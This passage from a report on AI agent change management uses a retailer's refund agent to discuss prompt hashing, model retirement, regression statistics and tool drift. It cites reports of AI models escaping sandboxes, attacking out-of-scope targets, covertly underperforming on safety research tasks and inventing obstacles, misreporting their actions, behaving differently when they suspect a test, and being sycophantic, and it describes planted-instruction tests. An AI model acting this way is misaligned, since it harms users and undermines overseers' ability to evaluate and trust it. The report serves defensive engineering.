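The retailer's own changes should be the easiest to notice because somebody proposes them, but people sometimes skip that step. In May 2025, someone changed the prompt of xAI's Grok without authorisation so that the chatbot gave a specific response on a political topic. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes the company's admission that the change had circumvented its review process for prompt changes.

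*Recursive Governance* (2026) describes a technical check for unapproved prompt changes. A registry stores the hash of each approved prompt, and each time the agent runs, the system compares the current prompt's hash with the stored one. A mismatch raises an alert and suspends the agent until someone reviews the change. NIST's general security catalogue has a similar option, an automatic response to unauthorised changes, which CSF Tools' *CM-3* reproduces. NIST leaves it out of its standard sets of controls, even the set for high-impact systems. Anyone who can edit both the prompt and the registry can get round the check, so different people should hold those two permissions.

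Permissions need the same treatment as prompts. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend logging every change to an agent's identity or privileges, auditing regularly for drift, and comparing the register of approved agents with the agents actually running.

Provider changes are harder to notice. Song argues that most changes to an agent's behaviour start outside the team that owns it, for instance when a provider retires a model or a data source changes its format. Song gives no count, but evidence from older software suggests operators often miss such changes. The FCA's *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), a review by the UK's financial regulator, found that most firms in its sample didn't track their suppliers' changes, and firms said suppliers often didn't tell them about changes. Of the incidents that regulated firms reported in 2019, 18% originated with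 third parties, and changes caused 22% of those third-party incidents.

The retailer can subscribe to release notes and retirement notices and, each time the agent connects, check whether the hash of the hosted connector's description has changed. Neither would reveal an unannounced change that leaves the description the same. To catch such changes, the retailer can run the same few dozen test tickets every night and look for a shift in the results.

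Even a company that knows its own release dates can struggle to interpret such a shift. Anthropic made three separate changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026, each affecting different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. At first, Anthropic couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation or reproduce the problems through its evaluations or its staff's own use. A downstream operator would have seen the same symptoms without knowing when the changes were made.

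Some changes happen during use, without anyone editing anything. The mix of tickets shifts in December, when far more parcels go missing than in the months when the retailer tested its filter. The agent's memory also grows. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a service agent very similar to the refund agent, which remembers that refunds led to good feedback and starts offering them to customers who haven't asked.

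Shao and colleagues tested this tendency by writing past experiences into an agent's memory in 40 cases from sales, service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time repeated what had earned good feedback before, against the interests of the customer or the business. The researchers wrote the memories to be tempting, so the figure shows that models are susceptible but doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. In a separate experiment, a coding agent spent three rounds drawing strategies from its own work. The rounds weren't designed to make it unsafe, but with those strategies in context it refused 54.4% of harmful requests, down from 99.4%.

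Memory changes without scheduled releases, so the retailer should save a copy at regular intervals and rerun its tests with that copy loaded. It should compare the results with the baseline rather than with the previous week's results. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of compliance with safety rules falling by 1% at each step, which leaves 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, after 50 steps. If each step took a week, an alarm that ignored drops of less than 2% would never go off in week-to-week comparisons, but would go off in the third week if results were compared with the baseline.

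The business around the agent can change too. If the retailer extends its returns period from 30 days to 60 and nobody updates the agent, every hash will still match, but the agent will turn away customers who are entitled to refunds. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP03 Augment change management to accommodate technical improvements and business requirements* suggests reviewing, perhaps quarterly, whether each agent still fits current policy, and automatically notifying an agent's owner when a related business process changes.

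### A change request from proposal to closure

NIST's guide to configuration management, Special Publication 800-128, gives the usual sequence for making a change. In the Missouri Office of Administration's summary, organisations identify and propose a change, review it, analyse its effect on security, test it and approve it before putting it into use. NIST's *September 2011 ITL Bulletin* (2011) notes that the guide includes templates for the change request and the security analysis, so operators don't have to create their own.

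Suppose the retailer wants a second shipping connector. Its request might contain the following.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Customer support manager |
| Reason | The present connector omits two couriers, so staff track 40 parcels a day by hand |
| Change | Add a read-only hosted connector, which receives tracking numbers and nothing else |
| Affected controls | Tool list, network list, text filter, rule on emailing couriers |
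| Tests and pass marks | 200 planted instructions in the connector's replies, with no forbidden refund paid; 300 ordinary parcels, at least 97% tracked correctly |
| Approver | Security lead |
| Release plan | A small share of tickets for a week, then the rest |
| Rollback plan | Remove the connector from both lists and restore baseline 14; staff go back to tracking by hand |
| Record | Results, approval, dates, problems found, new baseline number |

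The owner is responsible for the change until someone closes the request, including during the week after release, when problems are most likely to appear. The owner fills in the affected controls by checking the retailer's record of what each control depends on.

The owner should set the pass marks before running the tests, because a lower mark looks reasonable after a disappointing result. The marks should also allow for sampling error. If none of 200 planted instructions leads to a forbidden refund, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. That rate may be acceptable only if refunds are capped at $50.

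Someone other than the author of a change request approves it. Regulations commonly require this separation, known as segregation of duties, and it matters even more if an AI system wrote the request. Song would let a learning agent propose a change if it supplies the failures that prompted the change, test cases and a way to reverse it. The component that proposes the change must not be the one that runs in production, and it must never alter the criteria used to judge its proposal.

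The owner records the date and time of the release so that the retailer can match a later jump in refunds with whatever changed just before it. Closing the request and approving a new baseline are separate decisions. The retailer keeps baseline 14 as the version to return to until the agent with the new connector has run well for long enough. If the approver rejects the request, the retailer keeps that record too, because somebody will probably propose the same connector again.

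### Standard, normal and emergency changes

Filling in that whole form for every edit would take more time than most edits deserve. IT departments have long handled this with the change classes in ITIL, a widely used set of practices for running IT services. ServiceNow's *Change types* defines a *standard* change as a frequent, low-risk change with repeatable steps and a proven history of success. Standard changes are approved in advance. A *normal* change is assessed and authorised first, and Metro State's *Change Enablement* says the depth of assessment should be proportional to the risk. An *emergency* change can't wait, usually because something is broken. Boston University's *Engineering IT Change Management* allows staff to document emergency changes afterwards.

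The definition of a standard change doesn't fit agents well. Replacing an expiring key with an identical new one is the same operation every time, so last month's success is good evidence that it will work this month. Editing an instruction follows the same steps each time, but with new text, so 50 harmless edits are weak evidence that the 51st will be harmless. The retailer can approve the editing procedure and its tests in advance, but not the result.

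AWS sorts agent changes by technical scope (a prompt, a tool, a model or the architecture) and by business impact. That helps determine who should review a change, but a retailer mainly interested in safety would do better to ask how many customers, systems and dollars the change can affect, whether it weakens a control, and whether the retailer can reverse both the change and what the agent does under it. Reversibility is easy to overestimate, because restoring an old instruction takes a minute but doesn't recall the emails the agent sent under the new one.

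A change can count as standard if its reach is small, its effects are reversible, it weakens no control, and the retailer has made the same change before. Other changes are normal, with more scrutiny for those that do badly on any of these criteria. The emergency route should be open only to changes that reduce what the agent can do, because otherwise calling a change urgent becomes the easiest way to get a higher limit approved.

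The five changes below show how the questions apply.

| Change | Reach | Reversibility | Weakens a control? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording edit: "keep replies under 100 words" | Every ticket | Text in minutes, sent emails never | Not intentionally | Normal, light: one colleague and automatic tests |
| New model | Every ticket and every decision | Only while the provider offers the old model | Possibly several | Normal, full |
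| New connector | Parcels with two couriers | Easy to remove, but data already sent stays sent | Adds a source of untrusted text and a network destination | Normal, full, with security review |
| $500 refund limit | Claims between $50 and $500 | Limit at once, money with difficulty | Yes, deliberately | Normal, full, with finance approval |
| Urgent revocation of the payments credential | All refunds stop | The retailer can issue a new credential | No, it tightens one | Emergency: the person on duty acts alone |

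Raising the $500 limit is technically the simplest change, since it means editing one number, but it needs the most senior approval because a single decision in which the agent is fooled could cost ten times as much as before. The $2,000 daily cap would still limit the total, though probably not for long. If the 30 claims a day that staff now approve average $120 and mostly become automatic, they alone would come to about $3,600, and someone would soon ask for a higher cap. The request to change the limit should therefore cover the cap too.

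Revoking the credential should take seconds, and the paperwork should follow the next day. Giving it back is a normal change, because it restores the agent's access to money when the retailer may not yet know what went wrong.

### Which evidence to renew

A change's class determines how much review it gets, but not which tests to repeat. To choose the tests, the retailer can check each change against each control and mark "keep" where the existing evidence still applies.

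| Change | Resistance to planted instructions | Text filter | Refund cap enforced by the payments company | Staff approval | Alerts on refund patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording edit | Rerun a sample, including every severe case | Keep | Keep | Check how many cases reach staff | Keep |
| New model | Rerun in full | Recount what gets past filter and model together | Keep | Check how many cases reach staff | Relearn what is normal |
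| New connector | Plant attacks in its replies | Test on its replies | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| New payments interface | Keep | Keep | Try $50.00 and $50.01 | Check the amounts on screen | Check the units |
| $500 limit | Keep the results, but reconsider the pass mark | Reconsider the pass mark | Try $500.00 and $500.01 | Retest with larger claims | Reset the thresholds |
| Accumulated memory | Rerun with current memory loaded | Test whether it screens stored notes | Keep | Keep | Compare with the baseline |

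The payments company's cap applies even when the model changes, because the model has no part in enforcing it. The retailer should still check for split claims, which a more capable model may be more likely to try.

The table assumes that only one thing changes at a time. *AI Assurance* (2026) calls a simultaneous change of model and prompt the riskiest case, and recommends testing the new model with the old prompts before testing any new wording. Companies have good reasons to change both, since models respond differently to the same text. Anthropic spent weeks adjusting Claude Code for its Opus 4.7 model and released a new length limit in the instructions on the same day as the model. When it later removed lines from the instructions one at a time, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, so the new model wasn't the cause. An operator can release two changes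 together if it has tested each one separately.

An average can hide a serious failure here, as in attack tests. In Song's example, a release raises overall accuracy from 86% to 91% but introduces a 4% regression on a compliance rule, such as not leaking personal data.

Logs from the existing agent can supply some of the evidence with little effort. Suppose the retailer wants to lower the approval threshold to $20. It can use its logs to count how many past refunds the new threshold would have held. But it can't learn from them what the agent would do after a refusal, because the old threshold never refused those refunds.

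Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *AGENT-RISK*. They logged 7,200 runs of an unrestricted agent and considered two stricter rules that would each refuse risky commands and let the agent try again. Approval required a harm rate of at most 25% and a minimum task completion rate.

| | Harm rate from logs alone | After rerunning the blocked cases | In live tests |
|---|---|---|---|
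| First rule | 24.4% to 34.5% | 27.9% | 28.8% |
| Second rule | 10.0% to 45.1% | 15.8% | 16.5% |

The logs alone weren't enough to decide on either rule, because both ranges include 25%. Zhao and colleagues then restored the saved state at the point where each rule would first have intervened and ran the agent from there. From these runs they could reject the first rule and approve the second, the same decisions reached from the live tests. This took about half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to reach both decisions.

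The old logs were no help in assessing a change of model, because the new model reproduced none of 99 logged runs and so none of their outcomes carried over. For a rule that only stops the agent, the researchers could certify a harm rate of at most 6.4% if the log recorded when each harm occurred. Without the timing, the limit they could certify rose to 15.9%, because they couldn't tell whether the harm came before or after the stop.

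These experiments used open models in a simulated computer system and a simulated airline, so the percentages won't apply to refunds. But a retailer that wants to test future rules cheaply will probably still need to start saving the agent's state at risky steps before anyone proposes those rules.

### Too little review and too much

Anthropic's length limit was a small edit with a large effect. The instruction was to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100, unless the task needed more. AWS says it is a common mistake to treat prompt changes as low-risk, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that even minor edits can alter an agent's behaviour.

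But Anthropic had tested the edit internally for several weeks before releasing it and found no regressions, because its evaluations didn't include the one that later showed the drop. One of the other two changes introduced a harness bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and the bug got past several human and automated code reviews as well as end-to-end tests. More approvals would probably not have caught either problem. Anthropic's remedies were mostly better tests, including a broad set of evaluations for every change to the system prompt, run separately for each model.

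AWS warns that if review is too burdensome, teams will bypass it for urgent changes and create an informal "shadow process" with no records. The retailer's baseline would then be wrong without anyone knowing. As an example of proportionate review, AWS says a wording tweak with no business impact should move through quickly. This is consistent with its warning about prompt edits if the change still gets one reviewer and automatic tests, but skipping the tests would contradict that warning.

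Research on ordinary software gives some support for combining light approval with strong testing. DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, from Google's research programme on software delivery, reports no evidence that formal approval from outside the team, such as by a change advisory board, is associated with fewer failed changes. Such approval is associated with slower delivery, which leads teams to release changes in larger, riskier batches. DORA recommends review by a colleague, backed by automated tests, and would keep the board for coordination and for business decisions that involve trade-offs. By that reasoning, managers should decide on the $500 limit and leave the wording edit to the support team.

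The FCA's analysis of more than a million changes that financial firms made in 2019 also raises doubts about boards. Boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected nothing all year. About 3.8% of major changes caused an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes. The boards may still have helped, because major changes are harder and might have failed more often without review, and a board can improve a proposal without rejecting it.

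Like DORA, the FCA found that firms with smaller, more frequent releases had fewer failures. It also found that firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year did better than those with newer ones, which is a reason not to read DORA's findings as a case against formal process in general. Both sets of findings are correlations, and well-run firms may release often and make fewer mistakes for other reasons.

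Surprisingly few emergency changes in the FCA's data, only 1.5%, were followed by incidents. The FCA points out that firms may not have opened a new incident if one was already open, so the true figure could be higher. Some firms classed almost 20% of their changes as emergencies, compared with 3% to 5% across the sample. A share that high suggests that the normal route is too slow or that people are avoiding it. The retailer could track its own share to spot either problem.

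Operators can also score each change's risk automatically to decide which changes need the most attention. Meta uses a language model to predict how likely a code change is to cause a serious incident, and says this helped it drop major code freezes, periods when developers may not release anything. Few operators have as many past changes and incidents to train a model on, and a model trained on code would be little help in judging a change to a sentence in a prompt.

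All of this evidence concerns software whose failures are usually visible. If a payment system goes down, somebody opens an incident within minutes, but if a wording edit leads the refund agent to give out slightly more money, the loss may look like an ordinary bad week. The case for small, frequent releases is therefore weaker for agents unless each release comes with tests sensitive enough to detect such a small change.

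No study appears to compare approval processes for agents and count the failures that follow. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* lists which processes should govern updates as an open question. Song's method rests on constructed examples. The closest to field evidence is a four-month pilot of a testing tool called AgentEval, which *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes. The tool's alerts included 8 genuine regressions, 12 borderline cases and 3 false alarms, and its findings led the team to make 14 changes. This suggests that automated regression tests find real problems with a tolerable number of false alarms, but it provides no evidence about who should approve a change.

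The retailer can't easily fill this gap with its own data. If it makes 200 changes a year and 1.6% of them cause incidents, it should expect about three a year. A better process that halved the rate would leave one or two, but that drop could just as well be luck. The retailer would learn more by counting more common events, such as regressions that tests catch before release, edits the hash check finds that have no matching request, and the days each request waits for approval.

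## Replacing or updating the model

A new model affects every decision the refund agent makes, but the retailer often can't choose when it gets one. The provider decides how long each version stays available, some version names refer to different models over time, and the provider can change the software that runs a model without changing the model's name.

### What a version name fixes

An operator pins a model by requesting one exact version every time. The alternative is an alias, a name that the provider can redirect to a newer version. If the refund agent's harness requests an alias, the provider's next release goes live in the agent before anyone at the retailer has tested it.

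A model's name doesn't always show whether it is an alias or a fixed version. In September 2025, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*, aliases typically moved to a new snapshot (a frozen copy of a model) within a week of its release, and the company recommended exact version names for live products. From its 4.6 generation onwards, Anthropic also pins names without a date. It says it's a common misconception that claude-sonnet-4-6 leads to the newest version, and that it doesn't update the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or the configuration behind an existing name. But the similar name claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias until Anthropic retired that model in November 2026.

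A harness can have aliases too. For example, users of Anthropic's Claude Code can select a model by alias or by full name. The safest record for the retailer's baseline is the exact version name returned with each response, because it shows whether an alias has been redirected, wherever the alias was set.

### Retirement dates

According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gives customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic gave exactly 60 days' notice for Opus 4.5, from November 23, 2026 to January 22, 2027.

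OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three months for specialised variants, but may give only about two weeks for previews. It can also give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. GPT-5 and o3 got six months' notice and stop working on December 11, 2026. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are getting three months, which doesn't obviously fit the policy.

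Operators that rent a model through a cloud company may have different retirement dates. Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service each set their own schedule for Claude models. DigitalOcean gives 14 days' notice by default, though it may adjust this for models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Some hosts also replace the model themselves. Intertwinesys' *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a third-party tracker, lists automatic upgrades of standard GPT-4o deployments on Microsoft's cloud starting March 9, 2026, about three weeks before the model retired there. An operator that missed the notice could have ended up with a different model without editing anything.

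Anthropic retired eight models in 2026. Six of them lasted between 12 and 16 months, counting from the date in their names, and two older ones lasted about two years. A retailer that relies on one of these models should therefore expect a forced replacement roughly once a year.

A model can also become unavailable without notice. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) records that the company suspended access to both models on June 12, 2026, just after launching them. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* explains that the US government had imposed export controls on them. The government had lifted the restrictions by June 30, but at first only approved US organisations regained access to Mythos 5. A retailer with a refund agent pinned to Fable 5 would have lost that agent for more than two weeks unless it had already tested a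 second model.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

Anthropic's promise about weights and configuration evidently doesn't cover the safety filters around a model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists an update to Fable 5's biology safeguards, made after that model's release to reduce false alarms. Filters can also change which model responds. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when Fable's classifiers block a cybersecurity or biology request, Anthropic serves a response from an older Opus model. Customer support tickets should rarely trigger this, but if one did, a model the retailer had never tested could decide the refund.

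The serving software matters too. It distributes requests among the provider's servers and converts the model's calculations into words. In August and early September 2025, faults in this software made Claude's answers worse while the model names stayed the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three of them:

- A routing error sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs.
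- A misconfiguration on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.
- A change to the way the software picks each next word exposed a hidden compiler bug, which sometimes dropped the likeliest word from consideration.

The routing error began on August 5 and at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On August 29, a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing made the error more common, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour on August 31. Anthropic fixed the error on September 4, according to its status report, quoted in Willison (2025).

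Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it could still pass a test that scored only the final answer. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that users complained about. Claude runs on three hardware platforms, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes, and the faults affected them at different rates, which made the complaints look contradictory. Anthropic responded by making its evaluations more sensitive, running them continuously on the live service, and building better tools for investigating user reports.

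An operator would have struggled to detect the early stage. If the retailer ran 50 test tickets a night, with one request each, and 0.8% of requests were misrouted at random, the chance that at least one ticket was affected would be 1 − 0.992⁵⁰, or about 33%, and that ticket might well have passed anyway. At a rate of 16%, about eight tickets would have been affected, so a nightly test is much better at detecting a fault that affects many requests than one that affects few.

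On April 25, 2025, OpenAI deliberately changed the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT but kept its name the same. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began rolling back the update on April 28.

In a post-mortem published that May, OpenAI explained that it had combined several training changes that each looked beneficial, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Afterwards it said it would add such evaluations, give more weight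 to hands-on testing, and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics looked good.

A refund agent could easily develop the same fault. A model that is biased toward pleasing customers will approve more of the doubtful claims, which will raise customer satisfaction scores.

OpenAI seems to have applied the lesson in September 2026, when it dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, internal tests found that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and misreported what it had done, although it had improved in other respects. Even with better release decisions, developers still need better tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a long-running model failed during limited internal use in ways that the company's pre-deployment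 evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

### Safety can move either way

Upgrading the model can make an agent much safer. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox on more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3%.

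Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, the middle version in that sequence, was also less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed an operator's instructions to assert things it knew were false. If the retailer's instructions wrongly said that every delayed parcel was on its way, this version might be more likely to repeat that to a customer whose parcel the courier had reported lost.

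Two tests of similar-sounding behaviour ranked OpenAI's models in opposite order. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and measured how often they went beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and its successor GPT-6 Astra never did. The UK AI Security Institute ran simulated cyber security tasks in which a model could attack third parties outside the task's scope. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%.

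Both results can be correct, because the models were tested in different situations. Astra's rate fell substantially when the institute stated explicitly that anything not listed was out of scope, so the wording of the limits clearly affected the result. Operators write their own wording, so the retailer could learn little from either figure about how Astra would behave with the retailer's instructions and tools.

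A regression can also be hard to see. In November 2026, OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which thezvi quotes at length in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. OpenAI's researchers had noticed Astra abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. To check, they compared matched coding tasks. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* from IT之家, each pair used technically identical code, but the researchers changed the names, comments and documentation to present the work as either safety research or research on improving AI capabilities.

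Astra completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and 16% under the other framing, while GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. Outright refusals explained little of Astra's gap, since 5 percentage points remained when the researchers excluded them. The gap shrank to 0.75 points only after they removed every run in which Astra's reasoning expressed even a brief ethical doubt. Instructions to be careful made the gap 50% larger. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was strategically obstructing safety work, and excessive caution seems the most likely explanation.

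The matched-task method from safety research would also suit the retailer's refund tickets. The retailer could write pairs of tickets that state the same facts but differ in one way, such as whether the customer is polite or angry, or whether they mention a lawyer. If a new model handles the two versions differently, it has a fault that an overall pass rate could hide.

Small differences between versions may be due to chance. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives cheating rates on cyber security tests of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the other two models had a similar number of runs, chance alone could easily produce gaps of this size. The institute found no clear link between capability and cheating, and attributed much of the variation to how developers trained each model.

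### Comparing two versions task by task

The clearest way to compare versions is to put them in the same situation. After Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a July 2026 test, Anthropic replayed the record of the test from a fixed point with different models in control. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays, while three other models each did so in 0% to 13%.

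The retailer can do the same with a set of test tickets. Suppose it runs 500 tasks on each version, and the number of passes rises from 450 to 460. The totals suggest a modest improvement, but they don't show how many tasks went from passing to failing or the reverse.

| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 425 | 25 | 450 |
| Old version fails | 35 | 15 | 50 |
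| Total | 460 | 40 | 500 |

The new version fixed 35 tasks and broke 25. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results like these, ignores the 440 tasks on which the versions agree and asks whether the other 60 split unevenly enough to rule out luck:

```
statistic = (fixed − broken)² / (fixed + broken)
          = (35 − 25)² / (35 + 25)
          = 100 / 60
          ≈ 1.67
```

The usual threshold is 3.84, which two equally good versions would exceed about one time in 20, so a result of 1.67 is inconclusive. If the versions were equally good, each of the 60 tasks would be like a coin toss, and 60 tosses produce a split at least as uneven as 35 to 25 about a quarter of the time. The data are consistent with the new version being anywhere from 1 percentage point worse to 5 points better.

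If the new version had fixed ten tasks and broken none, passes would also have risen from 450 to 460, but the statistic would have been 10² / 10 = 10, which is a clear answer. A retailer that kept only the two totals couldn't tell these cases apart. The retailer should save the result of each task and keep its tests somewhere it controls. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation dashboard to shut down on November 30, 2026, which would have left some customers moving their tests just when they needed them to compare models.

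An inconclusive result doesn't show that the new version is safe, either, so someone has to read the 25 broken tasks. Suppose that 22 are clumsy emails and three are refunds to a stranger's card, and that the new version fixed no failures like those refunds. For those three tasks alone, McNemar's statistic is 3² / 3 = 3, still below the threshold, but three forbidden payments are reason enough not to release the agent.

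Critical failures therefore need a threshold separate from the overall score. It is reasonable to block the release after any new forbidden payment until someone has explained and fixed the failure. To show with 95% confidence that the rate of such payments is below 0.5%, the retailer would need about 600 independent trials without a failure. An attempted forbidden payment should count as a model failure even if the payments tool refuses it.

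### Repeated runs

A model's output is partly random, so the same version can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Suppose 100 of the retailer's 500 tasks each have an 80% chance of passing on either version. If each task is run once per version, about 16 of them would pass on the old version and fail on the new one (100 × 0.8 × 0.2), and about 16 would do the reverse. Chance alone would therefore produce about 32 switches, more than half of the 60 in the example.

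Operators used to reduce this variation by lowering a model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its choices are. Anthropic removed the setting from the version of its interface dated October 21, 2026, and requests that include it now return an error. A harness that still sends the setting could break when the retailer moves to that version.

The retailer can measure the variation by running the old version against itself. If two runs of the old version disagree on 50 tasks, 60 disagreements between the old and new versions aren't alarming. The retailer can then run each task ten times on each version and compare pass rates. If a task drops from ten passes to three, the new version is probably worse at it, but a drop from eight to seven is probably random variation. Alternating the two versions during the same hours keeps a temporary fault in the provider's service from looking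 like a difference between the models.

Running each of 500 tickets ten times doesn't give 5,000 independent results, because runs of the same ticket tend to succeed or fail together. The retailer should average the runs for each ticket first, then compare the 500 averages. Extra runs are most useful for critical cases. If a ticket leads to a forbidden refund 2% of the time, ten runs have only an 18% chance of revealing the problem. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 150 runs.

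Even large developers publish score changes that are probably noise. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI raised GPT-6 Astra's published coding score from 57.7% to 57.9%, a difference of two tasks in a thousand, possibly because it had run the test again. AWS recommends that operators check whether a difference is statistically significant before basing a deployment decision on it.

### When a model suspects a test

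Running a test more times doesn't help if the model recognises it and behaves differently as a result. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 and the closely related Fable 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested, and Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* notes that OpenAI reported more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives evidence from December that a recent model often considers whether it is in an evaluation.

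Test comparisons between versions can be especially misleading because the newer version may be more likely to suspect that it is being tested. Suppose both versions make a forbidden payment in 4% of cases when they believe the customer is real. The old version never suspects a test, while the new one suspects three tests in four and behaves perfectly in those. The new version would fail 1% of the tests, compared with 4% for the old one, and look four times safer, even though the two would do equally badly with real customers.

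This could explain some of the improvement in Anthropic's sandbox results and some of OpenAI's fall from 48% to zero, but neither set of results is enough to tell how much. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that Apollo Research considered its own tests of GPT-6 Astra somewhat useless because the model so often identified them as evaluations.

A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. The AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 often treated real targets as simulated to justify attacking them, so a model that mistakes real use for a test may take risks with real systems. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly warns in its guidance that agents may change their behaviour to do well in an evaluation even when none is under way.

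The retailer can at least make its tests harder to recognise by replacing tickets from "Test Customer" about order 12345 with old tickets that keep their original typos but have plausible dates and invented personal details. It can also search the model's output for remarks about being tested and compare test results with and without such remarks. This won't catch cases where the model identifies a possible test but its output doesn't mention it. After release, the retailer should compare the failure rate in its logs with the rate in its tests, and treat a large gap as a reason to distrust the tests.

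### Staying or upgrading

The strongest reason to stay on an old version is that the retailer knows how it fails. The retailer has tested that version with its own tools and instructions, and staff have seen it handle thousands of real tickets. Much of that evidence doesn't apply to a new model, which may also have faults that the provider's tests missed. A refund agent gains little from a new version that is mainly better at mathematics or programming.

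But the old version may be more dangerous. An operator that stayed on Mythos 5 because it knew the model well would have kept a model that reached outside its sandbox in 39% of Anthropic's scenarios. If an agent runs code near valuable credentials, a difference that large probably outweighs months of familiarity. The difference matters less for the refund agent, which doesn't run code and can't send money to a stranger's card, so the retailer can wait for better evidence.

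Waiting also makes the eventual change bigger. OpenAI's recommended replacement for GPT-4o is GPT-6 Luna, so an operator that switches only when it has to will skip several generations. If something gets worse, nobody will know which release caused it. The operator will also soon lose access to the old version, and will then be unable to run both on the same tasks.

For most operators, the best compromise is probably to pin the current version and test each plausible successor when it comes out. The retailer then upgrades when a successor passes its critical tests and offers a real benefit, while the old version is still available to return to. It should also keep a second model tested and ready, preferably from another provider, in case it loses access to the first without warning.

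A retailer that starts only when the retirement notice arrives has much less time to switch models. If it needs three weeks to test, two to fix any problems and two for a gradual release, it will use 49 of the 60 days' notice Anthropic gives. For Opus 4.5, those 60 days include Christmas, when the refund agent has the most parcels to track and staff have the least time to check its work.

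## Changing tools, instructions and memory

A change to the refund agent's tools, instructions or memory can alter its decisions even when the model stays the same, because all three put text into the model's context. A provider usually announces when it will retire a model, but the agent's hosted tools can change without notice, staff may edit its instructions every week, and its memory grows with every ticket.

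### How a tool affects an agent twice

A tool's code does something outside the model, such as looking up a parcel. The tool also adds a description and an output to the model's context. The model uses the description to decide when to call the tool, and the output to decide what to do next. The description works more like an instruction to the model, although programmers tend to treat it as documentation because ordinary programs ignore it.

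Suppose the shipping connector reports a parcel as "lost" only after the courier confirms the loss. The company that hosts the connector then changes it to report any parcel as lost after ten days without a scan. The tool's name, inputs and set of possible statuses stay the same, so every call still succeeds, but the refund agent now pays for parcels that are only late. If 200 parcels a month go ten days without a scan and 150 of them eventually arrive, refunds averaging $38 would cost the retailer an extra $5,700 a month (150 × $38).

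The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and recommend a standard format for descriptions that avoids persuasive language. If the retailer has two connectors and the company that supplies one starts calling it "the most accurate source", the agent may stop using the other.

### Local tools and their dependencies

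Many agents access their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through this standard. The retailer can install one on its own machines or connect to one that another company hosts.

The retailer can pin a local server to an exact version, but the other packages it relies on, called dependencies, may still change. The server's publisher often accepts a range of versions for each dependency, so a fresh installation may fetch newer ones. Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, reports that pinned servers silently pulled in new dependencies in tests by the security company Corelight. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, saw three tools return different error messages after being reinstalled at the same version numbers, because the software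 kit they share accepts two major versions of the library that checks inputs.

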